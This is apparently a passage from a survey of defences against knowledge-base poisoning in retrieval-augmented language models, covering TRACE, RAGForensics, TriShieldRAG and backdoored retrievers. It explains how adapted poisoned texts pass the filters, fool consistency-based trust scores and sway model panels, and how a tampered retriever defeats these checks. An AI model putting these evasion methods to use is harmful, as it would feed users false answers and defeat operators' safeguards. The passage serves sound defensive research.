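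At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88 percent of *PoisonedRAG* attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. In 81 percent of attacks, it also found at least part of the false answer, which an investigator can then search for. Honest passages that agree with each other can also trigger false alarms. The false alarm rate was 39 percent on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer. Attacks that plant a single text, such as CorruptRAG, are outside TRACE's scope because there is no other planted text for it to match.

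When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions are attacked. A detector that catches 98 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean questions would raise 98 true alarms and 999 false ones. TRACE, at its balanced setting, would raise about 88 true alarms and 13,000 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screening before a more careful check.

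### Tracing the text after a wrong answer

RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks*, starts from a user's report that an answer was wrong:

1. The system retrieves the top-k texts for the reported question.
2. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system removes the texts that do and retrieves again, so that lower-ranked texts move up.
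4. It stops when none of the top-k texts supports the reported answer.
5. The operator asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the error probably came from the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini as the judge, on three attacks and three datasets. The judge missed at most 3.2 percent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of legitimate ones. They also tried to mislead the judge by adding a sentence claiming that the text supports the correct answer, or by inserting the correct answer itself, and it then missed at most 4.7 percent of planted texts.

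The method calls the model once per text, which makes ten calls when the first search returns five planted texts and the next returns five honest ones. An operator makes these calls only for reported questions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question and this method took 9.0. TRACE also caught slightly more attacks, but the comparison used a sensitive setting and didn't include false alarms.

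RAGForensics works only after someone notices the error, and users may never report a convincing false answer. It also can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because it needs a specific answer to search for. It would probably miss InceptionRAG as well, because its judge reads each text alone.

The reports need checking because an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong. The judge would then accurately find that honest texts support the answer, and the system would remove those texts.

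### Layered defences that fail together

Since each method has gaps, an obvious response is to combine several. Mohanty and colleagues did this in TriShieldRAG, which has three layers:

- An entry filter blocks documents that show suspicious patterns, such as an exact copy of a target question.
- A trust score ranks the retrieved texts and drops the lowest.
- Three language models from different companies answer the question, and at least two must agree. If they don't, the system drops the least trusted third of the texts, searches once more and accepts the new vote.

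The table gives attack success rates for *PoisonedRAG*'s original texts and for a version adapted to this defence.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The attacker kept the false paragraphs but removed the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. Every original document had scored exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking, on the entry filter's pattern test, and only because it contained the copied question. Without the question, all 500 documents passed the filter. On Natural Questions, however, the change lowered the attack's success rate without defences by 23 points, because the copied question also helps with retrieval. The filter therefore makes the attack somewhat harder on that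 dataset, although Mohanty and colleagues write that the change has no downside for the attacker.

The other two layers should have caught what the filter missed. The trust score is

$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,\text{provenance} + 0.35\,\text{consistency} + 0.20\,\text{relevance}$$

and the system drops texts that score below 0.35. Consistency measures how many words a text shares with the other retrieved texts. Several planted texts about the same false claim share a lot of words, so they make each other look trustworthy. On average, planted texts became more consistent than clean ones once they made up 21 percent of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25 percent on HotpotQA and 56 percent on MS-MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected 50 percent.

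The experiment helped the defence by labelling the planted documents as poisoned, which set their provenance to 0.1. A text with that label, a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.8 would still score 0.415 and not be removed.

The panel of models has the same blind spot because all three read the same texts. In a separate test, Mohanty and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among five:

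| Planted texts among five | Attack success | Average agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all the texts were false. Choosing models from different companies had made their training more independent, but their evidence was no more independent. When the models disagreed, the system sometimes made matters worse by dropping a genuine text that the trust score had ranked last. Even without an attack, it dropped a genuine text for 11 of 100 questions because the models had phrased the same answer differently.

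The test covers one retriever and one panel, and the defence did measurable harm only on Natural Questions. However, any layers that judge a text by its agreement with the same retrieved set can fail for the same reason. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG's isolation is a sounder design than a panel that reads all the passages together. Isolation still fails when most of the passages are planted, so they also suggest limiting how many of the top-k texts can come from one source. An attacker would then need several sources to fill the top-k.

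### Why these defences miss a tampered retriever

Most of these methods look for something wrong with the documents, so they would miss the attacks in *Backdoor in the Loop*, where every document was genuine. RAGForensics might remove a genuine article that the retriever had been promoting, but the retriever could then fetch another.

A tampered retriever also undermines the measurements that some defences rely on. TrustRAG clusters passages by their vectors, and a retriever that supplies those vectors could place passages close together or far apart regardless of their content. RobustRAG's certificate assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages, but an attacker who controls the retriever can choose all of them or leave out every passage that contains the answer. The generator would then respond "I don't know" to each passage, leaving RobustRAG with no answers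 to count.

Further training failed to remove the backdoor in that study, so an operator who suspects the retriever has to test or replace it. One possible test is to compare its results with those of BM25, which has no trained weights to tamper with. The results often differ for other reasons, so a single odd result would mean little, but a consistent difference on questions that share a word would be better evidence of a backdoor.
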